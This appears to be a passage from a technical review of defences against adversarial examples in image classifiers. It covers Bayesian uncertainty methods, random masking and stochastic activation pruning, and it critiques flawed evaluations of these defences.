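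The oscillatory network lost 16 points to a transfer attack and only 10 to AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues tested showed the opposite pattern. Attacks using its own gradients did far more harm than images computed against an ordinarily trained copy, which hardly affected it.

The effect of predictive pretraining raises the same suspicion. Without it, the oscillatory network kept 64.98% accuracy under AutoAttack's random version and 67.05% under the transfer attack, so AutoAttack was the stronger attack, as is normal. Pretraining added 11.65 points to the first figure but only 3.54 to the second. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from making the network harder for AutoAttack in particular to fool. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and counting an image as correctly classified only if none of them succeeds. By that rule,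 the pretrained network's robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, and lower if AutoAttack fooled it on any image where the transfer attack failed.

Randomness probably contributes little to the result. Habibi and colleagues measured 76.81% in a run with fixed starting states and one term of the pretraining loss switched off. That network is deterministic, so the standard AutoAttack can be applied directly, with all four attacks and no averaging, and would be a harder test than AutoAttack's random version.

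## Whether Bayesian uncertainty resists or detects attacks

The argument for a Bayesian defence is that adversarial images lie away from the training images, and that a Bayesian network is uncertain there because training makes its sampled networks agree only where there are data. A system could then reject the images it is uncertain about, or average the sampled networks' predictions so that unrelated errors cancel.

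Bayesian uncertainty can miss an attack because an altered image may stay close to the training data, or because an approximate posterior may be confident far from any data. Even a good uncertainty estimate will have some weak points, and an attacker searches for images on which the sampled networks make the same mistake.

The evidence for the first step is mixed. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained an image generator that turns two coordinates into a digit, then placed smooth bumps of probability over the coordinates of the 0s, 1s and 4s. This gave them a set of images with a known probability density. When they attacked an ordinary network, the density fell as the images became adversarial, even while the images still looked like the originals.

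Gal and Smith discuss an earlier experiment that counts against their argument. A network was trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, one for each class, and still had adversarial examples lying exactly on the spheres. Gal and Smith answer that the network had not learned that rotation leaves the class unchanged. A network with that fact built in could learn both spheres from one point on each. The first step of their argument therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

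### Sufficient conditions for having no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith prove that a network meeting two conditions has no adversarial examples. For two classes, let $p$ be the averaged probability of class 1. A prediction is confident if $p > 1-\tau$ or $p < \tau$, where $\tau$ is a small margin such as 0.1.

The first condition is that every sampled network gives probability 1 to the correct class for each training image and for every transformed version that keeps the same label, such as a shifted copy. Because the averaged prediction is continuous, it stays confident and correct within some ball around each of these images.

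The second condition is that the mutual information between label and weights must be high everywhere outside the balls:

$$I(y;w\mid x,\mathcal{D}) > h(\tau).$$

Here $h(\tau)$ is the entropy of a two-class prediction with probabilities τ and 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1 it is 0.325, nearly half the maximum for two classes. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so outside the balls $h(p) > h(\tau)$, which puts $p$ between τ and 1 − τ. Predictions are therefore correct inside the balls and not confident outside them. Gal and Smith count only confident mistakes as adversarial, so no adversarial images exist.

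The proof is valid, but the second condition already contains most of the conclusion. Gal and Smith say that they do not prove that such a network exists, and they leave it to experiment whether any real network comes close. Continuity guarantees only that each ball has some radius. If that radius is smaller than the perturbation budget, the theorem allows the network to be unsure about images that a person would recognise at once. Because the theorem describes a classifier that may decline to answer, it does not guarantee robust accuracy, which counts every wrong label, confident or not.

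In their experiments, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo came closer to the second condition than dropout did. Its mutual information rose as the density of the images fell. Monte Carlo dropout had what Gal and Smith call holes, regions far from the data where its mutual information dropped to zero but that of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did not. They used the holes in an attack that needs no gradients. The attacker lays a grid over the generator's two coordinates, measures the dropout network's uncertainty at each point, and decodes the confident points that lie farthest from the training data. The resulting images don't look like anything recognisable, yet 76% of them received a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% for a one-step gradient attack. The sample was only 15 images, so the comparison means little, but the result confirms that the holes are easy to find.

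Gal and Smith also attacked a Bayesian neural network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, using an iterative gradient method that drew a new network for each gradient. When each pixel could change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack changed 14% of the Bayesian network's labels, against 52% for a deterministic network. At 0.2, it changed 32% and 97%. They point out that the attack did little better than random noise of the same size, which changed 10% and 23% of the Bayesian network's labels. But noise changed only 3% of the deterministic network's labels at either size, so the attack and the noise had similar effects partly because the Bayesian network was unusually sensitive to noise. The images were also synthetic and covered only three digits.

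### Gradients that cancel in the posterior average

A second argument does without rejection. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, start from the idea that real images fill only a thin surface, the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Given unlimited data and enough parameters, a network reaches zero loss everywhere on this surface. Moving along the surface then changes nothing, so any remaining gradient points away from it. The training data do not constrain the network off the surface. For every network that slopes one way there, another agrees with it on all real images and slopes equally steeply the other way. If the prior favours neither, the slopes cancel in the average over the posterior:

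$$\mathbb{E}_{p(w\mid\mathcal{D})}\left[\nabla_x L(x,w)\right] = 0.$$

An attacker who follows the average gradient has no direction to move in, even if each sampled network would be easy to fool alone.

The existence of an opposite partner for every network does not yet show that the two groups have equal weight in the posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, call the group's earlier cancellation result a conjecture and prove it for a narrower case, that of infinitely wide networks with independent normal priors and data on a flat subspace. An infinitely wide network of this kind is a Gaussian process, whose average output is a weighted sum over the training images $x_i$. In the simplest version,

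$$m(x)=\sum_i a_i\,g(x\cdot x_i), \qquad v\cdot\nabla m(x)=\sum_i a_i\,g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i)=0.$$

The sum is zero because a direction $v$ at right angles to the subspace is at right angles to every training image in it.

This proof concerns the gradient of the network's output, which is a better choice than the gradient of the loss. A smooth, non-negative loss is at its minimum wherever it equals zero, so its gradient there is also zero. The loss gradient is therefore zero for a perfectly fitted deterministic network too, but this does not make the network safe.

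Even for the output, a zero gradient at the starting image is weak protection, because the output can still change a short distance away. An attacker can start PGD from a random point within the budget. That point will usually lie off the manifold, where the theorem does not force the gradient to be zero. In a two-dimensional example that Bortolussi and colleagues plot, the gradient is zero along the line that contains the data but not in the plane around it. They claim a guarantee only against attacks that use gradients, and gradient masking alone could provide that guarantee.

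Real networks also don't meet the theorem's conditions. They have finite width, finite data and nonzero loss, photographs do not lie on a flat subspace, and practical methods only approximate the posterior. Carbone and colleagues concede that they cannot rigorously measure how close a given network is to the limit. The predicted effect does appear in a toy regression problem with data on a line in the plane. When Bortolussi and colleagues widened a network from 16 to 512 hidden units, its average slope away from the line fell from 0.056 to 0.013 under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from 0.43 to 0.12 under ordinary training. The Bayesian network was flatter at both widths, but widening also flattened the ordinary one.

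### The MNIST experiments and their correction

Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, which has the same format but shows clothing. They attacked 500 images from each, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 on a 0–1 scale, and averaged gradients over 250 sampled networks. PGD took 15 steps. For comparison, they moved every pixel by the full 0.1, up or down at random.

| Data and inference | Random signs | One gradient step | PGD |
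|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random signs did more damage than PGD in three of the four rows. Carbone and colleagues took this as confirmation that the gradients vanish, but it is also a familiar sign of gradient masking. They also found that the average gradient shrank as they included more sampled networks, but vectors pointing in unrelated directions have a small average too. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, and Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny gradient with meaningful signs could still produce a strong attack.

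Feng and colleagues examined the published code and found three faults. First, the attack averaged the gradients of the sampled networks' losses instead of raising the loss of the mean prediction.

The second was numerical. The networks' logits were so large that the calculation overflowed, and for many images the computed gradient was exactly zero. If one logit leads another by 100, the lower class has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, and the higher class's probability rounds to 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, which reduces a lead of 100 to a lead of 1, and then tested the finished images on the original network.

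The third fault was a softmax applied twice. Bayesian networks usually output probabilities, because they average after the softmax, but standard attack software is designed for logits and applies its own softmax. With ten classes, the loss is then 1.46 instead of 0 for a fully confident correct prediction, and 2.46 instead of infinity for a fully confident wrong one. This flattens the loss that the attack maximises.

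With these faults corrected, accuracy under forty-step PGD was 2.19% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.07% for variational inference, compared with the 97.0% and 93.8% that Carbone and colleagues had reported. Accuracy on unaltered images was 95.9% and 97.4% respectively. The original 97.0% under attack should have raised suspicion, because it was higher than the same type of network's accuracy on unaltered images.

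Besides correcting the faults, Feng and colleagues used a stronger attack, with a budget of 0.3 instead of 0.1 and 40 steps instead of 15. Some of the fall must come from this harder test, and their table does not include results for the same networks at 0.1 with only the faults removed. Bortolussi and colleagues published new results at 0.1, with 86.4% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for ordinary training, but their attack still averaged gradients. They also used ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the network, and again found the Bayesian networks more robust. ZOO depends on differences between outputs, so saturated outputs may hamper it in much the same way.

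Feng and colleagues dispute these experiments but accept the theorem. They say its analysis of the infinite limit does not seem to support the results reported for finite networks.

Their review also covered a 2021 method that adds a penalty to Bayesian training. The method's original test computed each gradient on a single randomly chosen network and used a PGD step size thousands of times larger than the budget, so every step landed on the edge of the permitted region. At a budget of 0.16, the method's accuracy on MNIST was 11.4% in the original test and 4.2% in the corrected one.

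### Bayesian and deterministic networks under the same attack

Finding faults in old experiments does not by itself show that Bayesian networks are weak, so Feng and colleagues trained their own. They compared ordinary training with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference, a newer method that fits a distribution over the functions a network computes. The attacker had full access and raised the loss of the mean prediction, estimated from ten sampled networks at each step. The final classification averaged 100. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, every network was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer design:

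| Training method | Clean | One gradient step | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Mean-field variational | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary (deterministic) | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |

Under the one-step attack, function-space inference appears to add twenty points of robustness. Under PGD, all four networks keep only 4 to 5% accuracy, about a tenth of what Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept at the same perturbation budget. A paper that tested only the one-step attack could have reported a large Bayesian advantage. Even the 4 to 5% is probably not robustness, since Feng and colleagues did not tune their attack to bring accuracy to zero and believe that it could.

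Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed too much computation for a ResNet-18, so the researchers ran it on a convolutional network with about 100,000 parameters. Under attack, this network's accuracy was 0.57% on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.3, against 1.10% for the deterministic version. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 0.1, it was 6.73%, against 8.02%. More faithful inference therefore did not make the labels more robust, at least in a network this small. Nobody knows how the exact posterior of a large network would behave.

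These budgets are large enough to break any undefended network, which could hide a modest Bayesian advantage, so Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of smaller budgets. Accuracy at these budgets varied a lot with random seeds and training settings, but they did not see the Bayesian networks do markedly better.

### Detecting adversarial images by their uncertainty

A network that mislabels an altered image could still be useful if its output showed high uncertainty. In 2017 Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial images by the uncertainty of a dropout network. According to Feng and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner soon broke this detector and most others of the time. Gal and Smith nevertheless cite Carlini and Wagner's paper among several in support of the statement that dropout had been "consistently effective" against attacks. In 2022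 Bortolussi and colleagues, who defended Bayesian robustness on other grounds, wrote that well-designed attacks easily fool detectors of this kind.

Feng and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that one can convert a good detector of adversarial examples into a robust classifier, although the procedure is very slow. A claim of reliable detection is therefore nearly as strong as a claim of robust classification and deserves the same scrutiny.

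Smith and Gal made the best-known later claim that uncertainty can detect attacks. They added dropout to a 50-layer network that distinguishes photographs of cats and dogs, and reported that mutual information in particular could help to identify adversarial images. They compared clean images, adversarial images and images with ordinary noise of similar size. Feng and colleagues found that the attack again applied softmax twice, and that two more faults affected the comparison.

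One bug was in batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the averages of the current batch during training and should switch to stored averages in use. The code left it in training mode and processed the clean, adversarial and noisy images in separate groups, so the averages could reveal which group an image belonged to. The other bug affected the noisy images, which served as controls. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code capped them at 1. This erased nearly all their content and made them look alike, and the network was then very confident about them. A detector can score well on such a test by accepting the near-blank controls and rejecting everything else, without recognising an attack.

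After Feng and colleagues fixed these faults, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy on the rest. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. They then attacked in two stages, first fooling the network with dropout off and then lowering uncertainty with dropout on. At a budget of 10/255, this attack cut accuracy to 2% and also defeated the detector.

Gal and Smith also ran a cats-and-dogs experiment, on a 13-layer network, and their result for dropout was weaker than Smith and Gal's. Under an attack designed only to change the label, an adversarial image received higher mutual information than a clean one 63% of the time with one dropout network and 77% with an ensemble of five, where chance is 50%.

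### An attack on label and uncertainty together

Feng and colleagues' main attack on detectors, PGD+, takes 40 PGD steps to change the predicted label and then 40 more to lower the predictive entropy, all within the original budget. It doesn't need the true label, because the first stage moves away from whatever the network predicts. The goal is to make every sampled network confident of the same wrong class.

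Feng and colleagues measure detection by average selective accuracy on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial. The system rejects the most uncertain images first, in steps of one percentage point from 0% to 99%, and the score is the mean accuracy on the remaining images across all steps. If the classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every adversarial one, accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the adversarial images first, which raises accuracy to 100% once half the images are gone, and Feng and colleagues give its average as 87.5%. Random rejection averages 50%. The worst detector rejects all the clean images first, and they give its average as 12.5%.

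Accuracy follows a curve, not the straight line assumed in the two extreme values, because each rejection also reduces the number of images in the denominator. When a perfect detector rejects a fraction $r$ of the images, its accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ up to $r = 0.5$. The true limits are close to 84.7% and 15.3%, so a score of 17% or 20% is slightly nearer to complete failure than the straight-line values suggest.

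| Data and inference | One gradient step | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST, mean-field variational | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST, function-space variational | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
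| CIFAR-10, mean-field variational | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space variational | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

(Scores can pass 84.7% when the attack leaves some images correctly classified, as the one-step attack did.)

Detection appears to work very well against the one-step attack, which may explain much of the early optimism. One step moves an image just across a decision boundary, into a region where the sampled networks still disagree. PGD continues until the average prediction is firmly wrong. On CIFAR-10, PGD alone made the network more certain about the adversarial images than about the clean ones, and the second stage of PGD+ added almost nothing. An attacker can therefore defeat the detector without knowing it exists.

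Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST is the exception. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.57%, but its uncertainty still separated altered images from clean ones with a score of 60%, where chance is 50%. It was also much less confident in its mistakes than the approximate methods were. This is the only result in the comparison that supports the original argument, and it fits Gal and Smith's finding that dropout has holes where Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has none. However, a score of 60% is still closer to guessing than to a usable detector. On Fashion-MNIST the score fell below 50%, although the approximate methods did worse there too, at 24% to 29%. The attack used ten sampled networks per step, and Feng and colleagues saw no need to try more, so the 60% is an upper limit.

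Bayesian networks are also commonly used to detect images of a kind absent from training. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed the usual test images with images from a different collection, and altered only the foreign ones to lower the network's uncertainty about them. Under PGD, the dropout and variational networks scored between 15% and 21%, at or near the lowest possible value. They assigned lower uncertainty to the altered pictures of clothing than to the digits they had been trained on. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 47% on MNIST and 45% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly worse than random rejection.

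### Attacks and detectors from 2025 and 2026

Arce and colleagues cite the re-evaluation as evidence that Bayesian methods do not guarantee resistance. They used their own attacks to manipulate the uncertainty of a very small variational network, with two hidden layers of ten units, trained on MNIST. The attacks raised its predictive entropy on digits and lowered it on images of letters, which were not in its training data. Changes with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.5 nearly erased the difference in entropy between the two kinds of image. Spread evenly over an MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 1, such a change would move each pixel by less than 0.02.

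Raising entropy was easier than lowering it, which matters for a system that rejects uncertain images. An attacker who wants the system to accept a wrong label has the harder task, but one who only wants to stop it from working can make it reject good images without causing any wrong labels. Gal and Smith's theorem does not protect against this, because their definition does not count an unsure answer as a failure.

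Other groups have since adopted PGD+. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) tests variational networks against PGD+, fifty-step PGD and an attack that raises predictive entropy.

New detectors based on uncertainty continue to achieve strong results on standard attacks. *USAD* (2026) reports detection scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for perturbations of eight sizes. Against AutoAttack, its detector scored 0.748 at the smallest size and 0.998 at the next, a large improvement on an older detector, SAMMD, which scored 0.107 and 0.310. Against the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, the USAD detector scored 0.196 and 0.634 at the same two sizes, and passed 0.96 only from the third size on. But these standard attacks aim at the classifier's label, and the scores do not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who also lowers the uncertainty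 it measures.

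## Random masks on pixels and activations

A random mask doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty, so it takes much less computation than a Bayesian network. Despite its name, the Random Mask defence never changes its mask, so any protection it gives can't come from unpredictability.

### A mask drawn once and kept

Luo, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Random Mask*, build the mask into a convolutional network. Each layer of such a network slides small filters over the image, and each filter fills a channel, a grid of activations that records how strongly its pattern appears at each position. They construct the network as follows:

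1. Choose the layers near the input and a drop ratio, such as 70%.
2. In every channel of these layers, pick 70% of the positions at random, separately for each channel.
3. Fix the activations there at zero and train the network on ordinary images.
4. Keep the same mask for every image in use.

The finished network is a deterministic classifier, so an attacker with full access can run ordinary PGD without EOT.

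Luo and colleagues expected the holes to help by making the network more sensitive to where features are. An ordinary filter runs at every position, so in their view the network detects a feature but makes little use of its location. With different holes in each channel, a filter responds strongly only to features whose layout fits its holes. A change that makes a patch of panda fur resemble a monkey's face should then have less effect, because the monkey's other features are missing. As evidence, they cut photographs into 16 tiles and shuffled them. An ordinary network still classified 82.66% correctly, but a masked one only 64.00%, so the masked network depends more on arrangement.

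Their main test was a transfer attack on CIFAR-10, which used images computed against an ordinarily trained network with a budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 95.33% | 7.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 87.30% | 86.00% |
| Random Mask, 85% dropped | 90.08% | 90.30% |

The masked network appears to do better under attack than on clean images, probably because Luo and colleagues attacked only images that the source network had classified correctly. They describe this selection in an appendix, whose one-step results exactly match those in the main comparison. Mądry and colleagues' 86.00% is a share of all test images, so the two figures are not comparable.

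The transfer attack was also the weakest of those that Mądry and colleagues had tried on their own network. With full access, Luo and colleagues obtained these results for PGD of four to ten steps:

| Share dropped | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.33% | 24.26% | 3.40% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 93.39% | 42.35% | 9.11% | 0.42% |
| 70% | 91.83% | 49.30% | 19.88% | 3.28% |

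The mask roughly doubles accuracy at the smallest budget and lowers clean accuracy by two to four points. At 8/255 the masked network has almost no accuracy left, whereas adversarial training kept 50.0% under seven-step PGD. Luo and colleagues give no white-box result for the network with 85% dropped, which did best against transfer attacks.

Keeping the mask secret would not help either. Luo and colleagues made one-step adversarial images against a network with 70% dropped, then tested them on separately trained networks. Accuracy was 23.3% with the same mask and 23.5% with a different one. When the images were made against an ordinary network, the masked network's accuracy was 49.1%. An attacker can therefore draw any mask at the same ratio, train a substitute and do more damage than with an ordinary network. The gap in accuracy also suggests that the masked network did well in the main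 test partly because it differs from the network the attacker used.

Another result also counts against the explanation in terms of varied holes. When Luo and colleagues gave every channel in a layer the same mask, the network withstood transferred PGD better at drop ratios of 50% (44.0%, against 26.5% with varied masks) and 70% (57.6% against 47.8%). Varied masks did better only at 90%. At that ratio, a shared mask hides most of the image from the first layer, and it cut clean accuracy to 74.3%.

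Luo and colleagues also argue that many images that fool their network would fool a person too, and so are not really adversarial. They base this on inspecting examples. The CIFAR-10 images they show had budgets of 16 and 32 on the 0–255 scale, two and four times the usual limit.

### Random cells and a vote

In *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) draw new random masks during both training and testing. For CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide, they divide each training image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and turn each cell black with probability 3/4. The network learns to classify what remains. At test time the cells are 4 × 4 pixels. The system makes 20 copies of the image, masks each one independently, classifies them all and returns the most common class.

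Xu and colleagues expect this to work for two reasons. Images are redundant, so a network can often recognise an object from a quarter of its pixels. Masking also removes part of the attacker's perturbation. With 3/4 of the cells black, only about a quarter of the total change reaches the network on average.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the mask removes the same share of the image as of the perturbation. Every visible pixel keeps its full change, so the $\ell_\infty$ size usually stays the same. The vote also combines 20 copies, and a given cell is black in all of them with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%, so nearly every altered cell reaches the network in some copy. The defence therefore relies on the perturbation failing when the network receives only part of it in each copy.

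Masking lowers clean accuracy only slightly if the system votes across several copies. An ordinary network scored 84.18%. The masked network scored 75.89% with one copy, 82.97% with seven and 82.65% in the main experiments, which used 20. Masking 4/5 of the cells instead of 3/4 lowered clean accuracy to 76.14%.

The journal version of *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme* separates masking in training from masking at test time. The attack is PGD with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255:

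| Masks in training | Masks at test time | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 84.18% | 40.29% |
| Yes | No | 84.65% | 6.13% |
| No | Yes | 49.39% | 69.37% |
| Yes | Yes | 82.65% | 84.78% |

Training with masks made the network much easier to attack when nothing was masked at test time. Xu and colleagues report an improvement of 78.65 points over this network's 6.13%. The improvement over the ordinary network is 44.49 points. In the third row, accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images, which is possible because Xu and colleagues attacked only images that the network had already classified correctly.

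They call the attacks white-box because the attacker knows the weights. But the attacker computed every image with masking switched off, and the defender then switched it on, so this is in effect a transfer attack from the unmasked network to the masked one. An adaptive attacker would use expectation over transformation (EOT), which is easy here because a mask only multiplies pixel values by zero or one and leaves the gradient of the visible pixels intact.

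Xu and colleagues argue that the number of possible masks an attacker faces grows exponentially with the number of cells. Athalye and colleagues had already countered a similar argument about random resizing and padding by sampling the random transformations. Xu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, so the 84.78% doesn't measure how well their defence would work against an attacker who knew about the masks. They also don't prove a lower limit on accuracy, although the designers of some other masking defences do so for patches and few-pixel changes. They compare their defence with four others, none of which uses adversarial training.

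### Pruning activations at random

Stochastic activation pruning differs from both designs in that it needs no training with masks. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, apply it to a finished network. Suppose that a layer has activations $h_1, \dots, h_a$. The defence gives each one a probability proportional to its size and draws from the layer $r$ times with replacement. It then sets every activation that never came up to zero and enlarges the rest:

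$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad \tilde{h}_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^r} & \text{if } j \text{ came up at least once,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The denominator is the probability that activation $j$ is drawn at least once, so the expected value of $\tilde{h}_j$ is exactly $h_j$. With four activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and four draws, the largest has $p = 0.4$, is kept with probability 0.87 and is then rescaled to 4.60. The smallest has $p = 0.1$, is kept with probability 0.34 and is then rescaled to 2.91. The network's average output still changes because the later layers are not linear.

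Dhillon and colleagues justify their defence by treating attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which the best strategy is generally random. This is a reason to consider random defences, but not evidence that pruning by size is a good one.

Dhillon and colleagues tested their pruning defence on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network and set $r$ equal to the number of activations in each layer. Clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 83.3%. Against a single gradient step averaged over 100 draws, they report accuracy gains of 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 points at budgets of 1, 2 and 4 on the 0–255 scale. At a budget of 16, the pruned network was 5.2 points less accurate than the original.

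They also ran an iterative attack with steps of size 1 and ten draws per step:

| Network tested | Source of the gradients | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 66.3% | 50.1% | 31.0% |
| Pruned | Pruned | 82.0% | 80.2% | 76.7% |
| Pruned | Original | 75.2% | 67.0% | 50.8% |

At a budget of 4, images made against the original network lowered the pruned network's accuracy by 26 points more than images made against the pruned network itself. Dhillon and colleagues say this is because iterative attacks on the pruned network are noisier. But an attacker with full access could have used the original network instead, so by their own results the defence's robust accuracy at this budget was at most 50.8%. The 26-point gap is also a clear sign of gradient masking.

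Athalye and colleagues soon reported breaking the defence, but Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the attackers' re-implementation had a flaw that weakened the pruning. The original attack did not work against a correct version, but a corrected attack cut accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The earlier figures of 9% and 0% therefore describe a weakened defence, though the correct version also fails. Gao and colleagues' rerun without averaging used Athalye and colleagues' published code, so it may share the flaw.

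Dhillon and colleagues compared pruning with several simpler sources of randomness, including dropout and random noise on the weights or activations. None of these made the network more robust, and they wrote that it was an open question why only pruning worked. Given the later attacks, a plausible explanation is that pruning mainly made the attack harder to compute. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which breaks another defence, similarly concludes that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defence uses it in a principled way.

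### Learning to ignore the randomness

Dhillon and colleagues suspected that dropout failed because training with it makes all the possible masks compute similar functions. Gao and colleagues developed much the same idea into a general argument about defences that change the image at random. Let $t_\theta$ be the random change and $F$ the classifier. A designer who wants good accuracy on clean images trains the network on changed images, which pushes it towards invariance:

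$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } x.$$

If this held exactly, the defence would do nothing, because any altered image that fooled $F$ would fool it under every draw and the attacker could ignore the randomness. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that a network that learns to recognise processed images is learning to ignore the processing.

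The argument depends on invariance on clean images carrying over to adversarial ones, but training enforces it only on images like those in the training set. Gao and colleagues accept that the argument might not apply to a defence whose random changes affected predictions only for adversarial images. Xu and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since masking barely changed clean accuracy but undid most of the attacks. However, those attacks took no account of the masks, so the results don't show whether the pattern would hold against an attacker who looked for a perturbation that works under most masks.

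Gao and colleagues prove their trade-off in a model where each "image" is a single number. The two classes, labelled +1 and −1, are equally common, and the numbers in each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on the label. The undefended classifier outputs +1 if $x$ is positive and −1 otherwise. The attacker can move $x$ by up to ε, always towards the other class.

The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$ to the input $x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, $x + \theta$ has mean 0 and variance 2 for class −1, so the classifier is right half the time. The attack raises the mean to 0.5, which lowers accuracy on this class to $\Phi(-0.5/\sqrt{2}) = 0.362$, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For class +1, the attack lowers the mean from 2 to 1.5, and accuracy falls from 0.921 to 0.856. Averaged over both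 classes, accuracy drops from 0.711 to 0.609, so 85.7% of the initially correct points stay correct.

Retraining moves the decision boundary to cancel the average shift, so the classifier outputs +1 when $x + \theta - 1$ is positive. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sqrt{2}) = 0.760$ without an attack and $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2}) = 0.638$ with one. A majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining noise. Because $\theta - 1$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the vote matches the sign of $x$, which is also the undefended classifier's output.

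| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, all points | Share of initially correct points that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |
| Random shift, no retraining | 0.711 | 0.609 | 0.857 |
| Random shift, retrained | 0.760 | 0.638 | 0.839 |
| Random shift, retrained, perfect vote | 0.841 | 0.691 | 0.822 |

The last column shows robust accuracy as Gao and colleagues define it. On this measure the random shift helps at first, but the gain shrinks and then disappears as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. Over all points, the random shift instead lowers accuracy under attack, and retraining and voting restore it. The undefended classifier also has higher accuracy over all points than both noisy versions for every attack budget below 1, which is the distance from the centre of each class to the boundary.

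The measures disagree because the random shift causes ordinary mistakes, many of them on points near the boundary that an attack could have flipped anyway. The last column excludes the misclassified points. A classifier that always answers +1 would score a perfect 1 in that column, because no attack can change its answers, although it is right only half the time. Counting only initially correct points is reasonable when two classifiers have equal clean accuracy, or when measuring how much an attack adds to ordinary errors. Comparing a masking defence with an undefended network requires accuracy over all test images.

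When Xu and colleagues masked 4/5 of the cells instead of 3/4, clean accuracy fell by 6.5 points but accuracy under PGD rose from 84.78% to 88.26%. They interpret this as a trade-off between clean accuracy and a stronger defence, but some of the rise may again come from leaving out difficult images.

In the model, the trade-off between robustness and invariance depends on the measure used. On both measures, however, the fully adapted defence is identical to no defence, so random noise gives no lasting protection.

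### The trade-off on photographs

Gao and colleagues looked for the same pattern on Imagenette, with a budget of 8/255 and a majority vote over 500 predictions. They tested BaRT with up to six transformations and Gaussian noise with a level of up to 0.5, neither of which is a mask. They attacked each defence before and after fine-tuning the network on images that the defence had processed.

With BaRT, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. The success rate of an untargeted attack excludes images the network already misclassified. After fine-tuning, the choice of measure hardly matters, since a network that is right on most clean images and wrong on nearly all attacked ones has little robust accuracy by any measure.

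The results for Gaussian noise are harder to interpret. At noise levels of 0.3 and above, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but succeeded far more often afterwards. A targeted attack fails if the network returns any class other than the target, even a wrong one, so a network that misclassifies images because of heavy noise can still look robust.

### Random masks added to adversarial training

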